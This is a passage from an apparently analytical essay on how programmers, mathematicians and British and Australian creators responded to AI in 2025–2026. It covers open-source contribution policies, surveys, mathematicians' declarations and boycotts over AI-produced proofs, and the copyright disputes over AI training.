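Relatively few projects ban AI contributions. Hora (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* examined the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. He found 281 policies on AI contributions, of which 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI and 14.9% forbade it. That is about 42 bans, or 2% of the projects. A smaller study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), found that 26 of 118 policies discouraged AI, a broader category than banning it. One project with a ban is the image editor Aseprite,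 which refuses code that AI has written or co-written.

The reasons for the bans are mostly practical. *You can contribute if you* (2026) finds that some projects want to spare maintainers the work of checking poor contributions. Another 16 cite uncertainty about the copyright of AI-generated code, which could cause legal trouble. Eight object on ethical grounds, such as harm to society and nature. Better output or clearer law might change the minds of the first two groups, but probably not the third. The copyright worry also differs from the consent grievance, since it concerns whether projects can safely use AI-generated code, not whether AI companies should have trained on theirs.

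Maintainers who permit AI often guard against poor AI contributions in other ways. Hora lists ten countermeasures, the most common of which are closing the contributions quickly, banning the people who send them and refusing fully autonomous agents. These rules penalize careless work, and a contributor with a month of training can satisfy them as easily as one with ten years.

Other collective action has also had little to do with skill, and has focused on credit, jobs and public harm. In November 2022 programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, alleging that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit its licences require. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter warning that the company's rush into AI endangered democracy, jobs and the climate. Video game testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax studios ratified a union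 contract in 2025 that includes protections on AI, but testers do not usually have the longest training.

### Why so few ask for rules

One explanation is that programmers still earn good money. Median pay rose by 5% to 29% in 20 of the roles in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey. SIEPR (2026), an economic research institute at Stanford, finds that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly, and that postings for software developers are rising. Linux Foundation (2026) reports that AI increased technical hiring overall in 2025 and 2026, though not at the largest organisations. The foundation sells training and certificates, so it benefits if people think technical careers are safe. The ability to write code by hand may have lost much of its value, but programmers' outcomes, in Adams's terms, haven't fallen yet.

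If pay keeps programmers calm about AI, those who lose their jobs should come to oppose it. Nearly one in ten Devographics respondents had been laid off in the previous nine months. Devographics publishes its data, so a researcher could check whether the laid-off respondents dislike AI more than programmers of similar age and experience who kept their jobs.

Programmers also gain from the tools. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of respondents who used AI daily viewed it favourably, compared with 62% overall. People who like AI will use it more, so this doesn't prove that using it won them over. Unlike most illustrators, an experienced programmer whose skill has become common can also benefit as a new user of the tools. Experience still helps to check the output, and 48% of respondents trusted AI only when they could easily verify its work.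 This advantage may shrink. Lawson has already begun using AI to review code that AI wrote, and was shocked at how well it worked.

*How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) surveyed people across the technology industry, including designers and product managers, about how AI had changed their view of themselves as professionals. About 49% felt "amplified", 14% felt less sure where they stood, and 5% felt less essential or less valuable. The 5% come closest to the complaint that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills, though they may not have thought their loss unfair. Designers and researchers were the most anxious, which fits the greater hostility to AI among illustrators.

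In the same survey, 51% worried that employers would expect more work for the same pay, while 22% worried about losing their jobs to AI. Someone who now produces twice as much for the same salary may well feel cheated, but over their present work rather than their past training. Higher pay or shorter hours would address this complaint without restricting AI.

Experienced workers also seem to think that the worst losses will fall on others. More than half of those surveyed would steer a newcomer away from their own role, and one said she was lucky to be later in her career because AI could build on what she already had. Workers early in their careers were the most likely to feel destabilised by AI. Years of experience may protect people in this industry. Recent graduates who studied for a job they can't get may have the best claim to have wasted their effort, but surveys of working programmers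 mostly leave them out.

A norm of sharing code could explain why programmers rarely demand payment for training data. Many have spent years publishing code for strangers to reuse and answering their questions for free. But sharing usually comes with conditions, and open-source licences often require credit. Stack Overflow sells access to its archive for improving AI systems, and it admits that chatbots don't always credit the people whose answers they use. Lawson and Orchard both shared their work freely, and both object to what AI companies did with it. At most, the norm weakens the grievance about consent, since programmers who give away their code have not agreed that their ability to write it should become worthless.

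Weak unions explain the lack of action against AI better than the lack of demand for such action. Few American programmers belong to a union, so they could not have copied the screenwriters' strike even if they had wanted to. But open-source maintainers need no union to ban AI, and most of those with a policy have chosen to allow it. This is the best evidence that a lack of organisation isn't the main obstacle, although these maintainers wanted help with their projects and were not competing with the contributors for pay.

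Finally, employers often require programmers to use AI, so heavy use is poor evidence of approval. In the survey by Segal and Rachitsky, a group of about 12% all resented the pressure to use AI, and they were the least optimistic about their careers. HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* (2026) reports that forced use accounted for 14% of critical comments on Glassdoor, second only to fear of replacement at 20%. Attitudes also vary with how employers introduce AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes an analysis in which 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders promised more than they delivered, compared with 7.2% at companies that delivered more than they promised.

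Employers' mandates to use AI can't explain programmers' favourable answers to the Stack Overflow survey, since employers don't see individual responses. The mandates may still hide some opposition, because a programmer who refuses to use AI risks her job and one who complains about it in public may seem unwilling to learn. A contract like the screenwriters', which lets a writer refuse to use AI, would address this without stopping anyone else from using it.

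## Mathematicians in 2026

In 2026, mathematicians signed declarations, formed an association and called for a boycott of OpenAI, although few of them had lost income to AI. Many programmers, by contrast, mourned their craft but kept using AI.

Mathematicians are a useful case because their losses are easier to tell apart. An illustrator can lose commissions, control of her pictures and the value of her skill all at once, so it is hard to tell which loss made her angry. Mathematicians have no royalties on their theorems to lose, because copyright protects the wording of a paper but not the theorem in it. Few had lost their jobs either, and DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) expects universities' need for teachers to protect today's students and postdocs for a few years. AI immediately threatened credit for solving problems, the standing of people who can solve hard ones, and the understanding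 they gain from trying. Fear of future job losses could still explain some of the opposition, especially among people without permanent posts.

### From the Leiden Declaration to the Riemann hypothesis

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met at Leiden University to discuss machine-made mathematics. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* over the next eight months and published it on 2 June. They ask mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use, to find and credit the earlier work behind an AI result, and to take responsibility for its correctness themselves. They want mathematical societies to oppose the use of papers as training data without consent, and governments to regulate the AI industry and fund public computing as an alternative to the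 companies' systems. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people have signed it.

These demands are mostly about credit and consent. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the drafting group, says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that mathematicians who never intended to help develop AI "are having their work used for this purpose without their consent." So people can object to their work being used without consent even when they lose no money from it.

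Meanwhile, AI was solving harder problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which held that certain systems of polynomial formulas can always be reversed by other polynomials. The counterexample was short enough for a tweet. Howlett (2026) writes in *The summer AI ate math* that a few months earlier a result like this could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing water or air can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

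Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). The medallists object that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value a solution for its ideas, which others then simplify until a student can learn them. They also object that companies rush out solutions without a proper write-up or citations. They make no specific demands, but they want mathematicians, companies and society to address these problems urgently.

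The medallists write that "years of training" used to give people understanding and the ability to ask new questions along with the answers. AI systems now produce the answers directly. The medallists value those years for what people learned during them. This is closer to the complaint about lost meaning than to the effort grievance, which is that years of training deserve a reward. But AI threatens the medallists' own standing less than that of other mathematicians, since they will keep their prizes. People who have yet to make their names may feel the effort grievance much more strongly.

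Terence Tao, the best known of the signatories, had changed his mind quickly. He had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. In July he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices." *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that two days before the statement came out, Tao wrote unhappily of "that infamous advertisement" and said companies were racing to develop powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society." Tao blames the companies' behaviour more than the technology, and he signed a statement acknowledging that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study. But the models also became much better over the same months, so the timing doesn't show whether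 their progress or the companies' behaviour affected him more.

On 12 September the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding, though its organisers had started work before the Navier–Stokes news. Membership is free and open to anyone doing mathematical research at graduate level or above. Members publicly promise not to work with commercial AI companies, even as consultants or in their publicity, and not to publish mathematical writing generated by AI. They can also join an "AI-free caucus" by promising not to use AI to find proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. In early October the association's *Members* page listed 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October there were 1,008, with 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

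A professor whom no company wants to hire gives up little by promising not to work with AI companies. Giving up AI in research is a bigger sacrifice, because a postdoc who does so may publish less than rivals who use it. But these promises bind only the people who make them, and the Association has about one member for every seven people who signed the medallists' statement in its first week.

The Association for Human Mathematics also objects to the AI industry's effects on society, the environment and the economy, on grounds that someone who never studied mathematics could share. Its complaint about mathematical training is that students are losing the chance to understand the subject deeply.

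On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files at once, which it presented as solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Association for Human Mathematics replied the next day in its *Statements* (2026): "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and accused the company of ignoring an advisory group on mathematics and AI, which had said that companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models.

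The advisory group's request goes further than disclosure or citation because it would leave hard problems for people to solve. Of these demands, it would do the most to preserve the value of mathematicians' skill. But someone could also support it to protect publication standards or to keep suitable problems for students.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof took about six weeks and is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepTech reports that members of the Lean community independently compiled the code and confirmed that it passed. A month earlier, Tao had guessed that people and AI might solve the problem together in about 2050.

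The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The objection about certainty is weak, because the computer check is far more reliable than a human referee reading 17 million lines. The objection about understanding is stronger. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun to write a version that people can read, which would partly answer it.

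The Association also called for democratic oversight of AI companies, citing the threat that uncontrolled AI growth poses to society rather than the lost value of mathematicians' skill.

### A survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs

The best-known protesters had permanent posts, but three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to hear from people who did not. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed their own department and then wrote a longer questionnaire for mathematicians elsewhere. They asked colleagues at other universities to send it to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. Between 17 September and 8 October, 268 people at nearly 60 institutions answered. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most worked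 in pure mathematics, and most were in the United States.

Some of the figures in the table come from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026).

| Subject | Gloomier answer | More hopeful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
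| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% expect it to be harder | 6.9% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI in their research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 69.9% includes every respondent who had become less likely to stay, so a person whose chance of staying fell from 60% to 55% counts the same as one who had given up. While 81% had considered changing their plans, only 8% had decided to. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check, and people who were upset about AI had more reason to answer it. If only half of eligible students and postdocs had become less likely to stay, that half would need to have been 2.3 times as likely to respond as the other half to make up 69.9% of the sample, which is possible for a questionnaire that spread through group chats. But nearly everyone answered before OpenAI's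 October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so opinion may have become gloomier since.

Of the 230 people who said whether they enjoyed using AI in their research, about 126 disliked it. Of the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62% paid at least part of it themselves. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents had the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT. Respondents used AI mostly to search the literature (85%) and find errors (68%), although 54% had used it to prove particular results and 13% to generate complete proofs.

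Competition helps explain why people pay for AI even when they dislike it. Suppose two postdocs want the same job, which is worth 10 to each, and using AI reduces each one's enjoyment by 2. If neither uses AI, each has an even chance of getting the job, which is worth 5. If only one uses it, she gets the job and ends up with 8, while the other gets nothing. If both use it, their chances are even again and each ends up with 3. Each is better off using AI whatever the other does, so both use it and end up worse off than if neither had.

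Someone in this position may want a rule against AI and still use it every day until there is one. One respondent would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels pressure to keep up, and would "strictly abide" by an agreement across the field. Programmers who use AI often may also want such a rule, but they could hardly expect rival companies to agree to it. Mathematicians have journals, hiring committees and societies that could set one.

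### Jobs, enjoyment and wasted years

Many respondents were afraid for their careers. One compared $2,000 of AI use for a professor with a $40,000-a-year postdoc, and did not trust university administrators to choose the postdoc. Another pointed out that established professors had proved their ability before AI could do the work, and asked how a hiring committee would recognise a talented newcomer if AI could replicate her papers. This fear is about skill as well as jobs, because if a good paper is no longer evidence that its author is good at mathematics, she can't use it to prove that she has spent her years of training well.

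The survey asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if its main creative task became "proof digestion", which means explaining machine-checked proofs through talks, survey articles and textbooks. DeepTech reports that more than half would not. The question assumed that there would still be careers, so people who answered it literally were not refusing out of fear of unemployment. Explaining a difficult proof would also still take years of training, so a loss of meaning explains their answer better than a sense of unfairness about the work they put into their skills.

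Some respondents said they would leave even though respondents' favourite parts of mathematics were understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, ahead of solving problems. But for many people, understanding comes from solving the problem. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who crosses it has never touched the rock walls of the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Some of those who said they would leave may also have doubted, as one respondent did, that anyone would pay for digesting AI proofs on a large scale, so fear for their jobs may have influenced their answers too.

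Only a few of the published comments directly express a grievance about effort. One respondent worried that AI had "cheapened" earlier papers that had taken "countless hours". Another complained that a person "with weaker concepts and close to no understanding of the field" could now produce the same results, which closely resembles the illustrator's complaint about the newcomer with an image generator. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the free responses, so they did not choose which to print. But they didn't ask whether AI was unfair to people who had trained for years, and some respondents who think so may not have mentioned it.

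Several respondents thought the fate of mathematics mattered little compared with AI's effects on everyone else. One would get rid of AI outside mathematics "in a heartbeat" but had no objection to trained, ethical mathematicians using it. Another compared each use of AI to shooting an innocent person but would use it if regulation solved most of its ethical problems, so even this objection was not a moral conviction. Brandenberger and colleagues report that the worries most widely shared among people with different views of AI were about its effects beyond mathematics, the strain on reviewers and unequal access to computing power.

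### Who gets the credit

In the MIT survey, 76.5% of respondents said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. This had already happened to some of them. One research group showed a visiting student its work in progress, which its members had agreed to do with little help from AI. The student later sent the head of the group, without warning, an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Other respondents had stopped talking about their unfinished work or listing open questions at the end of their papers, because a rival could give the questions to a model.

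The companies' own results raise a different question of credit. Alper and colleagues say models trained on published papers often fail to cite the work they draw on, and press releases about AI results often undervalue the human work that made the tools possible. The medallists think rushed announcements raise questions of plagiarism. It was also unclear who solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Howlett describes mathematicians using an "opaque combination" of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that mathematicians clashed over the result.

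Better citations would resolve the complaints about attribution, but they would do much less for a student who had spent two years on a problem that AI then solved. She might get a footnote for a useful lemma, but a hiring committee would still see that she had not proved the theorem. Like a fee paid to an illustrator for training data, the footnote would leave most of the grievance over the effort she put in. It would still be worth more to her than the fee is to the illustrator, because credit is the main thing mathematicians get from their results.

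But mathematics did not reward effort directly before AI either. The first person to prove a theorem got the credit, whether it took ten years or an afternoon. The mathematician Moritz Kaßmann says this was still the main standard for hiring and promotion until the end of August, DeepTech reports. Mathematicians accepted that a faster rival might beat them. If they now mind more when a model does, their reason can't only be that rewards should be proportional to effort. They may feel that a human rival has at least trained as they did, or they may find a race against a machine hopeless.

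### Mathematicians who welcome AI

In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" that has helped him prove new theorems, write software and prepare his teaching. He thinks mathematicians should decide what they need to protect before AI destroys it, rather than argue over whether AI is good or bad. He specifies that he finds AI useful "at this stage in my career", and a graduate student who still has to make a name may not. One respondent to the MIT survey was tired of tenured professors "pontificating" about understanding, which did nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety.

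Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the medallists' objections will "not age well". Mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof, and they already accept some arguments that are too long for one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, written by many people over decades. Mathematicians may have to interpret an AI proof together in the same way. Nguyen works for a company that sells AI. His comparison is still a good answer to anyone who says that nobody can yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though a poor one to the students who do not want to spend their careers interpreting machine proofs.

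Other mathematicians like AI for some tasks but find it threatening in others. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that people feel less threatened by AI that searches the literature than by AI that proves theorems. Miek Messerschmidt, a lecturer in Johannesburg, gave Claude a problem that had stumped him, and it found the answer within 30 minutes. He says in Allison's *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (2026) that he was relieved to be spared a dead end but also disconcerted.

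Mathematicians also disagree about working for AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI, where he said he would work on safety. An anonymous mathematics professor called this "a dick move". Tim Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, helped to verify one of OpenAI's proofs and did not sign the medallists' statement.

A few respondents to the MIT survey thought that AI might improve academic life. If publishing new results counted for less, universities might stop rewarding people for the number of papers they produced and value good teaching more. Another respondent thought it illogical to quit just because AI had become better at mathematics, since the subject is as beautiful as before. For this person, the years of study would keep their value even if nobody else rewarded them. In Adams's terms, this is a way of reinterpreting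 what one has gained from the work.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose a way to keep rewarding trained mathematicians without restricting AI. They expect the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which a career depends on being first and on publishing a lot. Universities would judge people more by their talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and less by their papers. A student who had used AI to write a paper she did not understand would struggle to answer questions at a blackboard, while one who had spent years learning the subject would do well. This would address the complaint that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills better than citations would, because a mathematician's standing would again depend on training. It would also help hiring committees recognise the skill of a newcomer whose papers AI could replicate.

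It would not create any jobs, though. In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced a $15 million programme for workshops, checking results produced with AI and developing standards. A commenter on Tao's blog estimated that this much money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and most of it will go to checking AI results and learning tools. Even if the committee judged her talk fairly, the student would still have reason to worry that universities would rather buy AI than hire a postdoc.

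## The British dispute over copyright and AI training

Mathematicians can't own their theorems, but writers, musicians and illustrators own the copyright in what they make. In Britain they used that right to defeat a government plan to let AI companies train on published works unless the owners objected.

### Four options

A company that copies works in the UK to train a commercial AI model generally needs the owners' permission. The previous, Conservative government had planned to drop that requirement and give owners no way to refuse, as Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) recalls, but it gave up the plan after protests. The Labour government that followed opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 with four options:

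- Option 0 would leave the law as it is.
- Option 1 would strengthen copyright so that AI developers need a licence in every case.
- Option 2 would allow "data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material, for any purpose including AI training, and owners could not refuse.
- Option 3 would allow data mining unless the owner had opted out in a form that machines can read, and would make developers disclose more about their training data.

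The government preferred option 3, which resembles the European Union's rule. Its effect would have depended on how many copyright owners opted out. If most owners of valuable works did, developers would have needed licences for those works, much as they do now. If few did, owners would have had to sell licences in competition with free copies.

Individuals would probably have struggled to opt out all of their work. An illustrator can put a notice on her own website, but her pictures may also be on a client's site or a fan's blog, which she doesn't control. It was also unclear whether opting out would affect models already trained on her pictures.

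### The campaign and the Act

The biggest protests came on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. The titles of its 12 tracks spell out "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies." On the same day, newspapers across the country ran an identical "Make It Fair" cover to protest that AI companies would use British creative work without permission or payment.

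Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the campaign "well-coordinated". The campaign had the resources that McCarthy and Zald thought a movement needs, and that translators lack: record companies, famous supporters such as Elton John and Paul McCartney, and newspapers that could give it their front pages.

The campaign also had allies in Parliament, which was debating a bill mostly about other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, proposed amendments on AI and copyright. In May the Lords voted by 272 to 125 for a version that would have made AI companies tell copyright owners which of their works the companies had used. Owners can hardly enforce a right to refuse if they don't know who has used their work. The amendment would not have banned training or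 set a price for it.

The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the amendment, and the Lords kept putting new versions back, which Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* calls "ping-pong". The Lords gave way in June, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 without Kidron's rule. Instead, the Act gave ministers nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report on AI and copyright (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

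### What 11,520 responses asked for

The government promised that people, not AI, would read every response to the consultation, and about 80 officials did so. The count in the UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) covers only the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that answered online. The count in the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also includes about 1,400 emails.

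| Option | Online responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1: require licences in every case | 88% | 81% |
| 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| 3: exception with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| 2: exception without an opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |

The government's preferred option therefore had almost no support. Some AI developers disliked it too, because they expected so many copyright owners to opt out that the exception would be useless.

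The gap between options 1 and 0 matters less than it appears to, because many supporters of option 1 were content with the law itself and wanted better ways to enforce it, especially disclosure rules.

These figures do not measure public opinion, because most responses came from the creative industries. Most technology companies that responded favoured option 3 or 2. More than 3,000 responses used templates circulated by campaigners. Even if all of these chose option 1, leaving them out would lower that option's share of all responses only from 81% to just under three-quarters. The templates therefore explain much less of the result than the mix of people who chose to respond.

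### What the government has done since

In a report published on 18 March 2026, the government said that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, and that it would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would help both the economy and the public. It plans to gather evidence, develop voluntary good practice on disclosure and leave the licensing market alone for now.

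One smaller proposal in the report might help skilled people directly. British law gives copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author, and the government proposes to abolish it. A client who wants to own the copyright in a picture would then have a reason to pay a person to make it, though a weak one, because works that people make with AI's help would still be protected.

Little has happened since. In August Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, which has 10,463 signatures, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government answered that it was still reviewing good practice. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture and media committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), also asked when the government would start the consultation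 on digital replicas it had planned for the summer.

So the campaign has stopped a change but has not yet won anything new. The existing law also does little about models that companies train abroad, as Getty Images found when it sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped many of its claims at trial, according to DLA Piper (2026). In November 2025 the High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an illegal copy, but only if it contained copies of the works, and nobody had shown that Stable Diffusion did. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal.

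### Effort, consent and income

The campaign's main argument was about consent. UK Music, which represents the music industry, told the government that consent "must be obtained, never assumed." The album's track titles describe training without permission as theft. Phelan's petition asks for consent, licensing and fair payment, and says it does not reject technology.

The second argument was that creators would lose licence fees, which UK Music put at millions of pounds, and lose income to competition from AI. Many individuals submitted a template saying that small creators were the least likely to opt out and the most vulnerable to AI models trained on their work. Dinenage makes a broader version of the argument in ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026).

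People in the dispute rarely argued that AI was unfair to those who had worked for their skills. Some respondents said that an exception would undermine the value of their work, which could include the skill behind it, but they usually tied this to copying or lost fees. Nobody seems to have proposed that the law protect the market value of an ability, and copyright would have been poorly suited to doing so.

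Copyright protects how a person expresses something in a particular work, but not facts, methods or concepts. The government's report gives the example of a cartoon mouse. Anyone can draw a mouse with ears, a tail and whiskers, but the particular way an artist shapes and combines them may be protected. The artist has a claim if a company copies her drawings of the mouse, but not if it licenses a million pictures by other people and its model learns to draw equally charming mice, however long she took to learn to draw.

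British courts used to treat an author's skill and labour as enough to make a work original. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about football fixture lists, that skill and labour alone were not enough. Even the old test only decided which works deserved protection, and gave the author no claim against a rival who had acquired the same skill with less work. (A separate right protects databases that took a significant investment to build, so the law can reward labour when legislators want it to. But that right too covers the database and not the ability to build it.)

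So the campaign's arguments, like the artists' earlier demands, are poor evidence that effort didn't matter to the people who made them. The government's report says that many responses were strongly negative about the development of AI in general, although the consultation asked about copyright. Some people probably used the copyright question to express other objections, but the report doesn't say what those were.

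The organisations leading the campaign also had less reason than their members to mention skill. Creators can transfer their copyright, often to record companies and publishers. A record company could be satisfied with licensing its whole catalogue to a music generator, even if the generator took work from the session musicians who played on the recordings. Requiring a licence protects the copyright owner, who may not be the person whose skill went into the work.

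Public opinion supports the argument about consent. In a 2024 poll for UK Music, 80% of British adults agreed that the law should stop AI developers from training on an artist's music without the artist's knowledge or permission. Other British polls have found large majorities in favour of making AI companies pay creators. But UK Music, an industry group, paid for the first poll, and the question mentioned no cost to the respondent, such as a more expensive chatbot. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether a company that had paid for all its training data should be free to sell a generator that puts trained illustrators out of work, because anyone who said no would be objecting to more than a lack of permission.

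### The case for letting companies train

AI companies and some researchers make three main arguments for an exception. The first is that a model learns from works and does not copy them. Google told the consultation that generative models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life science companies, said that the right to analyse lawfully acquired material should be the same for a person and a machine.

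This is a weak description of British law. The company downloads a copy before training begins, and that copy needs permission whatever the model later stores. Models also sometimes memorise the works they are trained on. A Munich court found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, and the Publishers Association pointed to a model that reproduced passages of a Harry Potter novel word for word.

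The argument is stronger as a view of what the law should be. A student may study an illustrator's published pictures, learn to work in her style and take some of her clients without owing her anything. One reply is that a student can fill only a few commissions a week, while a model can fill millions. Another is that the student had to put in years of practice. This appeal to effort may be part of why the comparison with a student annoys so many artists. But copyright law does not take effort into account, and it treats a gifted student who needs a month the same as one who needs ten years.

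The second argument is that licensing favours the largest companies. Developers train large models on billions of works, and licensing a billion of them at even a penny each would cost £10 million, before the cost of finding the owners. Google could afford that, but a new company probably could not. Large developers can also train in countries with looser laws more easily than small developers can. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, supported option 2 for this reason.

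Publishers reply that a market for licences already exists. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed work to AI companies or were discussing it. The Publishers Association cited an estimate that developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licences, which suggests that at least the large ones could pay more. Collective licensing, in which one body grants permission to use many people's works and shares out the fees, would save small developers from having to find every owner. But the Creators' Rights Alliance told the government that few deals had benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small.

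The third argument is that developers will invest elsewhere. OpenAI said that legal certainty in the United States had allowed it to invest there. The government was unsure whether changing copyright law would attract much investment, because companies also consider energy costs and computing power. Developers already train most large models abroad, so Britain has little training to lose. The risk is greater if Britain applies its copyright law to models trained abroad, as the Publishers Association wants, because some companies might then withdraw their products from Britain or release them late.

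The Startup Coalition pointed out that companies will train on British works abroad whether or not the owners opt out in Britain. A strict British law could therefore hurt British start-ups a good deal while doing little for British illustrators.

Some researchers want a narrower exception. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested reforms that support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than "look-alike essays … and images." Such a focused exception was the most popular alternative to the four options. It could let a company analyse medical papers to find new drugs without letting it copy songs for a model that writes competing songs. This would serve creators' interest in their income better than a pure consent rule, because the exception would depend on whether the product competes with their work.

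### Australia: payment without permission

The Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that using Australian work without the artist's control over it, including its price, was "theft", as the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) noted in a letter to him. AI companies kept pressing for a change. Anthropic linked a planned investment in Australia to certainty about copyright rules, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026).

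By autumn the government was considering a compromise. International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that leaked slides showed officials testing opt-outs. Other proposals would let companies train without risking a lawsuit if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. Another proposal was extended collective licensing, in which a licensing body also represents people who never joined it, unless they withdraw.

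These proposals separate consent from payment better than the British options did, because some would pay creators without asking their permission. Publishers and other copyright owners rejected the proposals in a letter sent on 19 October and published by the News/Media Alliance (2026). They objected that the proposals would reverse the default, letting companies take content without permission, and would reduce what owners could charge. The Digital Creators Coalition expects creators to get a tiny fraction of what their work is worth. So the owners may mainly have wanted a better price, which a right to refuse would help them get.

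Individual artists with no bargaining power might benefit more from a fund than from a right to refuse that they can't afford to enforce. On 24 November a parliamentary committee backed a new way to compensate artists. The governing Labor party and the opposition Coalition both supported it, but the music industry still opposed any change (Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026)).

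### The Anthropic settlement

The largest payment to creators so far settled a claim about piracy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, American authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them, but had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claim, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees and any share for the publisher.

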